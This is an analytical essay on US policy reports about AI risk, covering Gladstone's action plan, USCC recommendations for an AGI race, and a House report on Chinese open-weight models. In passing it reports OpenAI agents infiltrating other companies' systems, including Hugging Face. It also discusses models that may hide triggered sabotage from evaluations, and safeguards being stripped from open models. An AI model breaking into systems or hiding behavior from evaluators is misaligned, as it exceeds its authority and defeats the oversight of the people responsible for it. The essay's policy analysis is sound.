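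The Gladstone action plan says that AGI could destabilize global security in ways "reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons", with an arms race, wars between states, and accidents on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The comparison suited a bureau whose job is nonproliferation, and much of the plan adapts that field's tools, such as inspections, export controls and limits on who may hold dangerous materials.

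The comparison to nuclear weapons fits weaponization better than loss of control, since a warhead does not try to stop its owner from dismantling it. It is also weak on materials, because the uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant while developers keep finding ways to get the same AI performance from less computing. Harris and colleagues concede that this trend could eventually make controls on computing impractical. They suggest that regulators might look into blocking the publication of research that makes AI more efficient, but admit that this could hurt American industry and might not be feasible.

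Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, a detailed essay by a writer who shares many of the fears in the report, criticizes the plan for covering only loss of control that follows from a technical failure to align a system. He thinks people could also give control away while every system works as designed, because companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't. Much of this would be passive loss of control, and a license that depends on technical tests would not stop people from delegating too much.

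### Five lines of effort

The plan groups its recommendations into five "lines of effort", which start with steps that the president could take alone and end with treaties.

1. *Interim safeguards.* Within one to three years, the executive branch would create an AI Observatory to follow the field, require basic safeguards from developers, set up a task force to oversee them, and control exports along the AI supply chain.
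2. *Preparedness.* Agencies would train their staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency, and write contingency plans.
3. *Research.* The government would pay for work on safety, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and would develop standards.
4. *Law.* Over four years or more, Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and rules on civil and criminal liability.
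5. *International controls.* The United States would try to write the safeguards into international law, found an International AI Agency to check that countries obeyed, and run a supply-chain regime with its allies.

The plan centers on a proposed Frontier AI Systems Administration, which would license the training and deployment of models above a certain amount of computing power. Above a higher amount, Congress would make training illegal. The agency could raise that ceiling as evidence accumulated that the best models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, but he had not proposed banning the next generation of models.

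The action plan bases the levels on breakout time, a term from nuclear policy for how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. In the plan, it means how long someone starting from scratch would need to train a model equal to the best in existence. Regulators would first decide how much warning they wanted, then set limits that would provide it. The plan's worked example aims for 18 months to train a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

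Regulators who wanted 18 months of warning would have to keep track of fairly small groups of chips. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 computing operations to train, according to one outside estimate. By a rough calculation, about 450 of the Nvidia chips that were the industry standard in 2024 could do that much work in 18 months if they ran constantly at their rated speed, and perhaps 1,400 could do it at more realistic speeds. Meta alone expected to own 350,000 of these chips by the end of 2024.

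The thresholds in the example come out correspondingly low. Mowshowitz sets out the plan's four tiers, which look like this with his placing of the models of the time:

| Tier | Operations used in training | Treatment | Models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10^23 | Largely free | Most AI systems |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 | Developers must test whether the model belongs in tier 3 | |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | Developers must keep the weights secure | GPT-3.5 |
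| 4 | Over 10^25 | Too risky to develop for now | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |

A model in tier 2 would also move up to tier 3 if it scored 70 percent on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general and academic knowledge. TIME described the ceiling a little differently, saying the agency might set it just above the computing used for GPT-4 and Gemini. The difference probably comes from uncertainty about how much computing those models took. Either version of the example ceiling would have kept the industry's largest training runs at about their existing size. Tier 2 begins at a thousandth of the 10^26 operations that Hawley and Blumenthal later chose for their testing bill.

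The plan would also make developers liable for failing in a duty of care, which would include securing their models' weights and preventing the infiltration of other people's systems. This duty would clearly have applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents infiltrated another company's systems. Some violations, including defying an order to stop, would be crimes. The plan also urges the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison as a penalty.

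The emergency powers address loss of control most directly. If AI threatened to cause irreversible harm, officials could suspend a license, order a company to halt particular work or take precautions, and, at the extreme, impose a general moratorium. A company could sue for its losses if the order later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the word "emergency" but thought the government needed some such power. Its usefulness would depend on someone noticing the danger in time. OpenAI at first failed to do so in July 2026, and a regulator would have known less than the company. The AI Observatory and the warning framework are meant to address this problem, though they could do little if laboratories failed to detect the danger.

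### What the interviews can show

Harris and colleagues talked to more than 200 people in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and AI labs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the team sought out skeptics as well as worried researchers, and met executives and staff from policy, safety and capabilities teams. The team also brought together weapons experts from several US agencies to challenge its analysis and recommendations, a useful test that few policy papers get. Those experts were probably better placed to judge the argument about weaponization than the one about loss of control, since their experience is with weapons that people use on purpose.

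The plan's evidence from the laboratories is mostly anonymous. Anonymity was reasonable, because insiders risk their jobs by talking, and the plan drew attention partly because it reported what safety staff would not say publicly. But nobody outside Gladstone can check who the speakers were, how well they knew the systems, or whether their colleagues agreed.

Mowshowitz accepted the general picture but thought the interviews would not persuade a skeptic. By his reading, the claim that laboratories lack measures against loss of control rests on the accounts of three people. A skeptic could assume these were the three most worried people out of 200. He wanted to know what share of the interviewees thought their own laboratory was unprepared.

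One of the three described a laboratory that tested agents without any monitoring or controls, and whose staff did not fully understand the agents' newly enhanced abilities. The account is more believable now that OpenAI has described failing to notice what its own agents were doing, but it still comes from one unnamed person and concerns one unnamed laboratory.

The best-known figure in the plan has the weakest support. Gladstone privately asked some experts at frontier laboratories to estimate the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Harris and colleagues call the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. The number of experts became clear only after publication, when, according to Krietzberg (2024) in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, one of the brothers wrote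 on X that the team had asked only "5-10" people. He added that the 20 percent answer was somewhat of an outlier, and that those who worked on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case.

There are several reasons not to lean on this range.

- It records the lowest and highest answers from a handful of people whom Gladstone chose, so it says nothing about what laboratory staff in general believed.
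- The phrase "global and irreversible effects" is vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI operation that swung a presidential election might qualify.
- The question covered any AI incident. Someone worried only about terrorists with a chatbot could have answered 20 percent, so the figure is not an estimate of loss of control at all.

The absence of a catastrophe in 2024 did not prove these experts wrong either, because someone who puts the risk at 4 to 20 percent expects nothing to happen at least four times out of five. The estimates show only that some people who worked on the leading models in 2023 or early 2024 thought a disaster within a year was a real possibility. That is useful to know, but it isn't enough for a legislator to decide how strict a law should be.

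The Gladstone action plan concedes more about loss of control than its headlines suggested. It says there is "no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI system will behave dangerously", and none that it will behave safely. Harris and colleagues reason from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, and they acknowledge that this method has significant limitations. Krietzberg, who read the full document for TheStreet, complained that it claims evidence for uncontrollable AI without exploring that evidence. Harris and colleagues argue that policy needs a wide margin of safety because the worst outcome is so severe and permanent. Their critics object to banning a product based on a theory about its successors.

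### What the plan offers on China

Harris and colleagues do not name China in the plan's executive summary. They write that countries may race to build their own advanced AI, and that this race would make deadly accidents and wars more likely. People who make the China argument also describe a race, but they worry about losing it, whereas Harris and colleagues consider the race itself dangerous, whoever is ahead.

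The action plan gives three replies to the objection that regulation would weaken American companies. First, it says the rules would affect only the few developers of the largest models. Second, it concedes that a law would slow down a company that moves fast by putting everyone else at risk, and it accepts that result. Third, it argues that mandatory security would help the United States, because a rival that can steal American models benefits from American research without having to do it. The last argument is a strong case for security rules, but it does little to justify a ceiling on training.

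The action plan also warns that too much regulation could backfire. Overly strict American chip controls could strengthen chip industries abroad, and Washington would lose its influence over the supply.

The plan is weakest on what happens after the domestic rules take effect. It moves from American law to agreements with allies, and then to an international agency that would verify compliance. Mowshowitz asked why China would sign, and found no explanation of what it would gain or how the regime would work without it. The United States might try to cut China off from chips altogether, but he doubted that it could. He did not accept that any American regulation would hand China the lead, because he thought Chinese developers got almost all their AI abilities from the United States, by copying open models or by spying. He expected that if Congress adopted the example thresholds exactly, developers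 would leave mainly for Britain and other friendly countries.

Jeremie Harris told GZERO that mechanisms built into chips could let countries that did not trust each other check that each was keeping to a treaty. These mechanisms would help enforce a treaty once countries had agreed to one, but they would not give a reluctant government a reason to agree.

### The critics and the replies

Some critics rejected the subject of the report. In discussing the plan, Krietzberg cited earlier remarks by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House. Venkatasubramanian had said that there was "no science in X risk", meaning the risk of human extinction, and wanted officials to deal with the harms that AI was already causing. Harris and colleagues argue in the plan that governments can address both kinds of risk, in proportion to the threat. That is fair, although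 a new agency would compete with others for money and attention.

David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, took a middle position. He told Krietzberg that there was a lot of hype but also real threats, and that AGI was still a long way off. He still approved of securing the supply chain and saw value in all five lines of effort. As his reaction shows, much of the plan can be supported without accepting its forecast. Better security at laboratories and better-informed officials would be worth having even if AGI were decades away, but the ban on large training runs would not. Gladstone acknowledges that regulation could do harm if the technology arrives more slowly than it expects, and notes that AI companies may have incentives to exaggerate how soon it will come.

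Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed training ban without an outside shock. He said existing US policy used computing thresholds to trigger reporting and other duties, but never to forbid a training run. He also doubted that a ban on publishing model weights would work, since open-source developers could move to Europe.

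Mowshowitz supported the plan's structure but objected to its numbers. He thought the lowest realistic ceiling was 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher than the example, and that 10^28 was more likely. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments on his essay that all the numbers illustrated how a regulator might calculate consistent thresholds, and that none was a recommendation because any figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway, so the authors should have chosen ones they would defend.

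A reader of the essay made a better case for low thresholds than the essay did. The reader argued that developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, and regulators rarely tighten a threshold once they have set it, so a threshold that looks right today will soon be too loose. Another reader pointed out that a limit on computing would push researchers to find more efficient methods, which would make computing a less reliable measure of ability.

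Mowshowitz also thought the plan left out two of the best arguments against regulation. One is that governments often regulate badly, and the other is regulatory capture, which Marcus and Hawley had raised in the Senate ten months earlier.

Other critics questioned the authors' interests. Beall had left Gladstone, and on the day the plan came out he launched Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that hoped to make AI an issue in the 2024 elections and get a safety law passed that year. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) charged that the taxpayer-funded report had also served to promote the committee. The article also linked Edouard Harris to effective altruism, a movement whose members have done much to publicize extinction risk from AI. It cited his posts on the forum LessWrong and his past work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,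 which had long warned about superintelligence.

In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris said that the committee was entirely independent and that Gladstone had no part in the timing of its launch. He said the State Department had wanted neutral technical analysis and the firm had taken no outside funding. Mowshowitz also wrote that the effective altruism movement had not funded Gladstone. The brothers cited their history in Silicon Valley as evidence that they wished the industry well.

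The coincidence of dates doesn't affect whether the plan's argument is sound, but it looks bad and gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss the plan. Gladstone's more ordinary interest got less attention. The firm sells AI briefings to government employees, and the plan recommends that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI.

### What the government did with it

The White House did not take up the recommendations. Its spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, told Egan that President Biden's executive order on AI was the most significant action any government had taken, and she urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Congress has not created the Frontier AI Systems Administration or anything like it.

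The bureau had commissioned the study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. TIME asked the State Department what it had decided and got no reply, so it is unclear whether the plan influenced even the office that paid for it. Staff may have used the analysis in ways that left no public trace, but the public record contains a contractor's statement and no official recommendation.

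According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the European Union adopted a computing threshold in its AI Act in June 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill with another, and President Trump revoked the Biden order that had introduced the first such threshold. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the new administration as committed to American dominance in AI and to innovation over restrictive regulation, but still wanted it to prepare for dangers that included loss of control (CNAS, 2025).

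By 2026 several of Gladstone's ideas were being discussed again. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous systems, and a call from leading scientists for an international body to contain AI risks. The plan should not get credit for these, because Altman had asked senators for similar bodies before Gladstone published anything, and the incidents of 2026 gave legislators separate reasons for such proposals.

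### The 2025 report on a superintelligence project

In April 2025 the two brothers published a second study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), on what it would take for the government to back the building of superintelligence. The USCC had helped to spread the idea by recommending a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The brothers spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and laboratory staff. Many passages in the published version are blacked out.

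The emphasis had moved to espionage. Harris and Harris write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that the United States has no lead until the laboratories are secure. Their evidence includes public cases of Chinese hacking and theft, and insiders who said that foreign states regularly stole model weights. One researcher told them of a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of the spying. When the claim about weights appeared in 2024, Mowshowitz pointed out that no stolen model had turned up elsewhere, and that it would be surprising if every thief had kept quiet about it. Attempts at theft are well documented, but the published evidence is not enough to show that every leading laboratory has almost certainly been penetrated.

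Loss of control has its own chapter. Based on discussions with 12 current or former researchers at frontier laboratories, the brothers report that it is unusual to hear odds below 10 percent that people will lose control of superintelligence once someone builds it. More typical estimates run from 10 to 80 percent. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 4 to 20 percent of the year before, because the earlier question asked about any AI incident during a single year, while this one concerns only loss of control and assumes that superintelligence already exists.

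The sample is a little larger and better described, and the question is much more relevant. But the answers range from unlikely to very likely, which mostly shows that the researchers disagreed. Harris and Harris noticed no difference between researchers who had a financial interest in a laboratory and those who did not. They take this as evidence that fear of losing control is not a tactic for winning favorable regulation. Twelve people are too few to settle that, though the result slightly supports their view.

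According to the report, the laboratories have a fairly clear plan for building superintelligence by using AI agents to speed up AI research, but their plans for controlling it rely on scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made. The report therefore recommends that any national project give the people responsible for control real authority. They would help approve risky training runs, a full-time expert on control would report directly to the project's leaders, and the government would pay for research that companies have little commercial reason to fund. The project would also need the power to halt development if control looked too difficult.

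The two documents differ on China. The 2024 plan ended by proposing an international agency and inspections. In 2025 the brothers write that no national-security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russian violations of a missile treaty and China's nuclear buildup, and would accept an agreement only if technology could verify it without trust. They think such technology is years away, though they want the project to help develop it. Their first priority is now a substantial lead over China, which would include active efforts to slow the Chinese program. They accept that this could lead to escalation but argue that the existing course already carries that danger.

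Like Amodei in 2023, the brothers argue that a longer lead would give the United States time for safety work, in their case developing ways to control a superintelligence. But they warn that pushing on toward superintelligence without the necessary tools could create more problems than it solves, and that competition will press the project to deploy systems before those problems are solved. They also write that the country cannot let fear of failure hold it back in a race with the Chinese Communist Party. They leave open the choice of not building superintelligence if it looks uncontrollable, but say it depends on much better intelligence about China's progress.

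## The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's reports

Gladstone AI advised the State Department as a contractor, and nobody in government had to adopt its views. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress in its own name, so a warning in its annual report would count as a recommendation from a public body. But the Commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress race to build artificial general intelligence.

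### How the Commission works

Congress created the Commission while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with commissioners Michael Kuiken and Leland Miller, Kuiken recalls that Congress approved the closer trade relationship but wanted someone to keep watch on China and on the executive branch.

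Congressional leaders choose the Commission's members. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, appointed Kuiken, who had been his national-security adviser. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, appointed Miller, who runs a firm that collects data on the Chinese economy. The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and its staff turn the year's research into a report of several hundred pages.

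According to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), the commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses that year, took briefings from the intelligence community and other agencies, and traveled to Taiwan and Japan. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Some of what they learn goes into a classified annex, so the public text is not a complete record of what they heard about AI.

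The Commission's recommendations are not binding. Kuiken argues that they still matter, and says the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the Commission. He also cites government screening of American investment abroad as the kind of idea that starts with the Commission or with members of Congress. He is not a neutral judge, and when he gave the interview Congress had not yet put either idea firmly into law. But the Commission is better placed than a contractor to get its ideas into legislation, because congressional leaders appoint its members and the yearly defense bill includes a lot of China policy.

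Kuiken and Miller also say that members of Congress spend their days on immediate problems, which Kuiken calls the "alligators closest to the boat", while the Commission looks for future ones. That division of labor should have favored a warning about losing control of an AI more capable than any in existence, but under the Commission's mandate the problem would also need a connection to China.

### The first recommendation of 2024

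The Manhattan Project was the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission's first recommendation in 2024, out of 32, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It named two steps:

1. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and would provide the money.
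2. The secretary of defense would give items that the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first.

*Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay that the policy writer Dean Ball published that week in Hyperdimensional, explains that the second step, a DX rating, would put the government first in line for every advanced chip Nvidia sold, space in the big cloud companies' data centers, the models themselves, and even industrial electrical transformers. It would not let the government seize anyone's property. Ball thought the rating came close to government command over any resource the project needed, and that the bill might conceivably reach hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years.

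The Commission did not say how much the program should cost, which agency should run it or when it should finish. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

The Commission's definition of AGI was also inconsistent. It first describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to the usual meaning, but then says they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. A program that built a system matching human ability would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, so Congress could not have told from the text whether the program had succeeded.

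The wording of the definition also changed. In the week of its release, MeriTalk and Ball both quoted it with the word "usurp", so that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the Commission's published text now has "surpass". "Usurp" was almost certainly a slip. Read literally, though, it means to take power without any right to it, so the first version described something like the loss of control that Russell and Bengio had warned senators about in 2023.

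Neither of the two steps addresses how anyone would control an AGI once the program had built it. The Commission's mandate partly explains this, since a body that studies China can reasonably leave the safety of American products to others. But the commissioners were proposing an American program to build the technology that the warnings were about, so whether its staff could control the result was a question about their own proposal. The Harris brothers, who studied the idea of a national project soon afterward, wanted control specialists to have a say over risky training runs, and the Commission could have recommended the same in a sentence.

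The Commission's ten highest-ranked recommendations do not mention loss of control, AI safety or alignment. Neither do the key findings about AI in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the AGI proposal. In the chapter's opening pages, "alignment" refers to Xi Jinping's efforts to bring Chinese research into line with the Communist Party's priorities.

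The commissioners did worry about machines that might act against their owners. In the same 2024 list, they asked Congress to consider restricting or banning imports of autonomous humanoid robots controlled by Chinese entities, and of power-grid batteries that involve remote servicing or monitoring. They also supported new rules on vehicles, industrial machines and appliances that Chinese companies could access and update remotely. The concern in each case was that a Chinese company or the Chinese government could control the machine, so the recommendations would not cover an American robot that ignored its American owner.

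The 2024 summary mentions cooperation with China on AI, which the two governments had agreed to pursue in late 2023. It lists this with climate change and fentanyl, in a passage about how China had kept working against US policies anyway. The commissioners also wrote that China used the promise of dialogues on narrow common interests to derail American competition with it. A member of Congress who accepted this view would probably see talks about keeping AI under control as another such dialogue.

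### Was China racing?

Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The technology chapter draws on the February 2024 hearing at which Helberg gave the opening statement, recorded in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024).

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report and its 344 endnotes for support for Helberg's claim. He found a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend building it. Hyperdimensional makes the same observation, which seems to show conclusively that the report does not document a Chinese AGI program.

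The chapter shows a Chinese government determined to lead in advanced technology and investing heavily in AI, including military uses such as unmanned weapons, data processing and decision-making. It also describes China's earlier national crash programs. Project 596 gave the country an atomic bomb in 1964, and two later programs, begun in 1986 and 1997, funded work that led to a supercomputer that was for a time the world's fastest. This is evidence that Beijing could organize its own Manhattan Project and favors that approach, but not that it has started one.

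On AI specifically, the Commission judged that the United States was ahead of China in AI models and total computing power, and that the United States and like-minded countries were ahead in advanced chips. It found that each country had some advantages in data, and described China's record as one of "mixed success". These findings could be used to argue for protecting a lead, but they do not describe an emergency that calls for wartime powers.

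The report's best argument for the program doesn't depend on what China was doing. The commissioners wrote that some technologies give a lasting advantage to whoever masters them first, and that a country that leads in them will tip the balance of power. If AGI is such a technology, the United States would want it first even if China were not pursuing it. But the chapter does not argue that AGI belongs in this group, and Hyperdimensional questions whether it does. Ball compared AGI with electricity and computers, which every modern military needs but which no country would have tried to acquire through a single secret project. He also noted that several of the military uses in the chapter, such as drones and better target recognition, probably don't need a system like AGI.

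Lovely offered evidence on the other side. China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry was about $190 billion, which looked to him like ordinary industrial ambition. This evidence is also weak, because a 2017 plan reveals little about what Chinese leaders thought after ChatGPT, and Lovely later agreed that it was not the best guide to their intentions. He put more weight on the Commission's failure to find evidence. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

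He also found basic mistakes. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model". These errors do not refute the report's argument about the balance of power, but they suggest that few people who knew the technology well had read the drafts. Those readers would have been the most likely to ask how the program would control what it built.

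The AGI recommendation was a large proposal with little evidence behind it. Ball thought it read like an insertion, and guessed that some of the commissioners had floated it to test the public's reaction. Kuiken has since said that he proposed the idea to his colleagues, which fits part of Ball's guess. In the ChinaTalk interview, Miller explains that commissioners drive the agenda and that staff often push back when a claim lacks evidence. Apparently, staff either did not challenge the AGI recommendation or it stayed in the report despite their challenge.

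The critics objected for different reasons. Ball explicitly set aside whether a race would be safe and raised practical problems, such as who would lead the project, whether the leading companies would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could work on it, and whether the military would ever release the result to the public. He also doubted that the United States would win if both countries ran centralized programs, since China can build power plants and data centers faster. Lovely did raise the problem of control, pointing out that the United States, the only superpower with a government commission calling for such a race, had no plan for controlling what it produced.

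### The commissioners answer

In February 2025 Axios interviewed Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair. Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be headed toward AGI and that the United States had to be "the first mover". The government would sign contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the atomic bomb and the moon landing. The Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

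The interviewer then asked Kuiken whether he thought the danger of humans losing control of AGI was real, and how the Commission had factored it in. Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," and said most people would agree with him. He said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which people would have to confront and discuss.

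The first part of Kuiken's reply does not address the fear that AGI will escape its makers' control, which applies whether or not the makers are American. He acknowledged that there were risks, but did not say whether loss of control was one of them or how the Commission had weighed it. His answer assumes that whoever builds AGI will control it, as a government controls a bomb. People who warn about loss of control dispute that assumption.

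Schriver answered the question about regulation. He thought the Trump administration wanted to unleash American companies but was not "completely allergic" to rules as things developed, so the lack of them did not worry him yet. He made the usual argument about China, saying he would worry more about being "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". He left room for regulation later but did not say what would make it necessary.

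The two men had better support for their argument about surprise. In the weeks before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came much closer to the leading American models than many people in Washington had expected. Kuiken said he had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. This is a sensible rule for a defense planner, because underestimating a rival is more dangerous than overestimating one.

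If commissioners should assume that China is further ahead than it looks, then finding no sign of a Chinese AGI program can't count against the recommendation, and neither can anything else short of Chinese failure. DeepSeek's success showed that Chinese engineers could build an excellent model cheaply, but not that their government had a program to reach AGI first.

Nobody in the interview applied the same reasoning to loss of control. The possibility of being caught without warning is at least as strong a reason to prepare early for unexpected AI behavior as for a rival's unexpected advance.

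### 2025: the race drops out of sight

A year after the AGI proposal, the Commission was focused on other subjects. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) draws on six hearings with 50 expert witnesses. The hearings covered subjects including Chinese manufacturing, China's relations with Russia, Iran and North Korea, Southeast Asia, space, and energy.

Kuiken and Miller promoted the 2025 report in their ChinaTalk interview. They argued for an agency for economic statecraft, meaning the use of tools such as sanctions and export controls against rivals. They also discussed supply chains for rare earths and medicines, a gap in quantum software, and synthetic biology in space. AGI does not appear in ChinaTalk's outline of the conversation, although Kuiken himself had proposed the race to build it.

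The commissioners may have thought they had made their point. The administration had already committed to American dominance in AI, and private companies were spending heavily on the goal the Commission had wanted public money for. There is no reason to think second thoughts about control contributed to the change of subject.

The Commission's 2024 definition of AGI remained in use after the campaign for AGI ended. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper from March, repeats the definition in a list of key concepts but describes a very different competition. It argues that China's factories can adopt AI quickly because the country's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need less computing power to deploy, and that the factories then generate industrial data nobody else has. Controls on the chips needed for training may not stop this.

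If that is right, China could gain a great deal from AI without trying to reach AGI first, which further weakens the idea that the AI race has a single finish line. The paper also moves the discussion further from loss of control, because it is about who profits from widespread use of fairly ordinary systems.

### 2026: reviewing Chinese models

The Commission released its next report on November 18, 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two men who had defended the AGI race now led the Commission, Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair, and both gave opening statements. Gertz writes in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the report is 705 pages long and came out days before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

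The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's chapter on AI, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's efforts to control the AI "stack", meaning all the layers that AI depends on, from the silicon in the chips to the finished model.

Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the Commission's 30 recommendations, two more than the year before. The Commission marked ten of them as most important. One of the proposals about AI and chips would make sellers of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales took no capacity that American buyers needed. This proposal belongs with the export-control bills. Another concerns Chinese open-weight models, which the Commission thinks may bring data and cybersecurity risks. For certain uses, including critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data, it wants independent security evaluations, time-limited permission,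 and better disclosure of a model's origin.

The second proposal has much in common with what Altman, Marcus and Bengio asked for in 2023, when they wanted outsiders to test powerful models and a public body to license them. It differs in two large ways. First, it covers models based on their country of origin rather than their capabilities or effects on the public. Second, the testing would be for leaks and security holes. An evaluator might find a model that disobeyed its users by chance, but nothing in Radio Free Asia's summary suggests that anyone would be looking for one.

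A review of Chinese models would not have covered the OpenAI agents, which ran on American models. The Commission can fairly say that American laboratories are outside its remit, though it took a broader view in 2024, when it proposed paying those same laboratories to reach AGI.

Reporters who covered the report wrote about AI's military and political dangers. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the finding that the Chinese armed forces want Nvidia's best chips for military AI, and that Chinese companies had used such chips remotely through data centers in other countries, including Malaysia. Ta Nea's *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) quotes the Commission on China's "intelligentization drive", the Chinese military's term for building AI into command, targeting, logistics and weapons.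 Gertz highlights influence campaigns that use AI to reach the American public. These are all deliberate uses of AI. An army that puts AI into its chain of command also risks the AI misbehaving there, but these accounts focus on the harm the systems could do if they work as intended.

### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

Two days later, two Republican House committee chairmen published a report on the same models. Andrew Garbarino of New York leads the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar of Michigan leads the Select Committee on China. They announced their findings in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), whose title broadly describes their main concern.

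During the seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and researchers. The investigation examined a specific question much more thoroughly than anything the Commission had published to support its case for an AGI race.

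The chairmen name several dangers:

- *Dependence.* American firms adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports from the findings that American models can cost up to 30 times more for the same amount of text. In August 2026, 60 percent of the American requests passing through one popular routing service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove.
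- *Copying.* Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distill American models, the practice Michael had complained about to senators in May.
- *Cyberattacks.* An American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits without help, at about the level of an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip out such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used Chinese AI tools.
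- *Hidden behavior.* The last of the five findings is that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Only the finding about hidden behavior comes near loss of control. Dependence concerns who supplies the technology, the copying is a kind of theft, and the bank break-ins are examples of weaponization.

As worded, that finding could mean three things. A developer might have trained a model to do something harmful when it receives a signal, which would be sabotage. The model might have security flaws that nobody intended. Or it might pursue aims that neither its developer nor its user chose, in which case the user could well lose control of it. In their foreword, the chairmen lean toward sabotage. They write that a company that installs a model also lets in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that those developers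 increasingly "answer to Beijing".

Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy". He points out that any AI system presumably carries risks that evaluations might not detect, and that companies ought to allow for them wherever a model was made. He is right. The chairmen found a real weakness in how people test AI, but they treated it as a feature of Chinese AI when it applies to American models too.

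DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. This approach gives a company some protection against both a planted flaw and a model with aims of its own, even if the company doesn't know which it is facing.

The chairmen's remedies depend mostly on whether a model is Chinese or American. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The first group is about building an American alternative, which Uren calls the best idea in the report.

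This is hard to reconcile with the warning about cyberattacks. If Chinese open-weight models are dangerous because anyone can strip their safeguards, an equally capable American open-weight model would be dangerous for the same reason, and its developer could not recall it either. The chairmen could reply that the Chinese models are already available, so an American one would add little danger and would end the dependence on them. That is a reasonable reply about criminals, who will use whatever they can download. It does less to address the worry about loss of control, because every organization that runs a capable model without its safeguards is another place where the model might get away from its operators.

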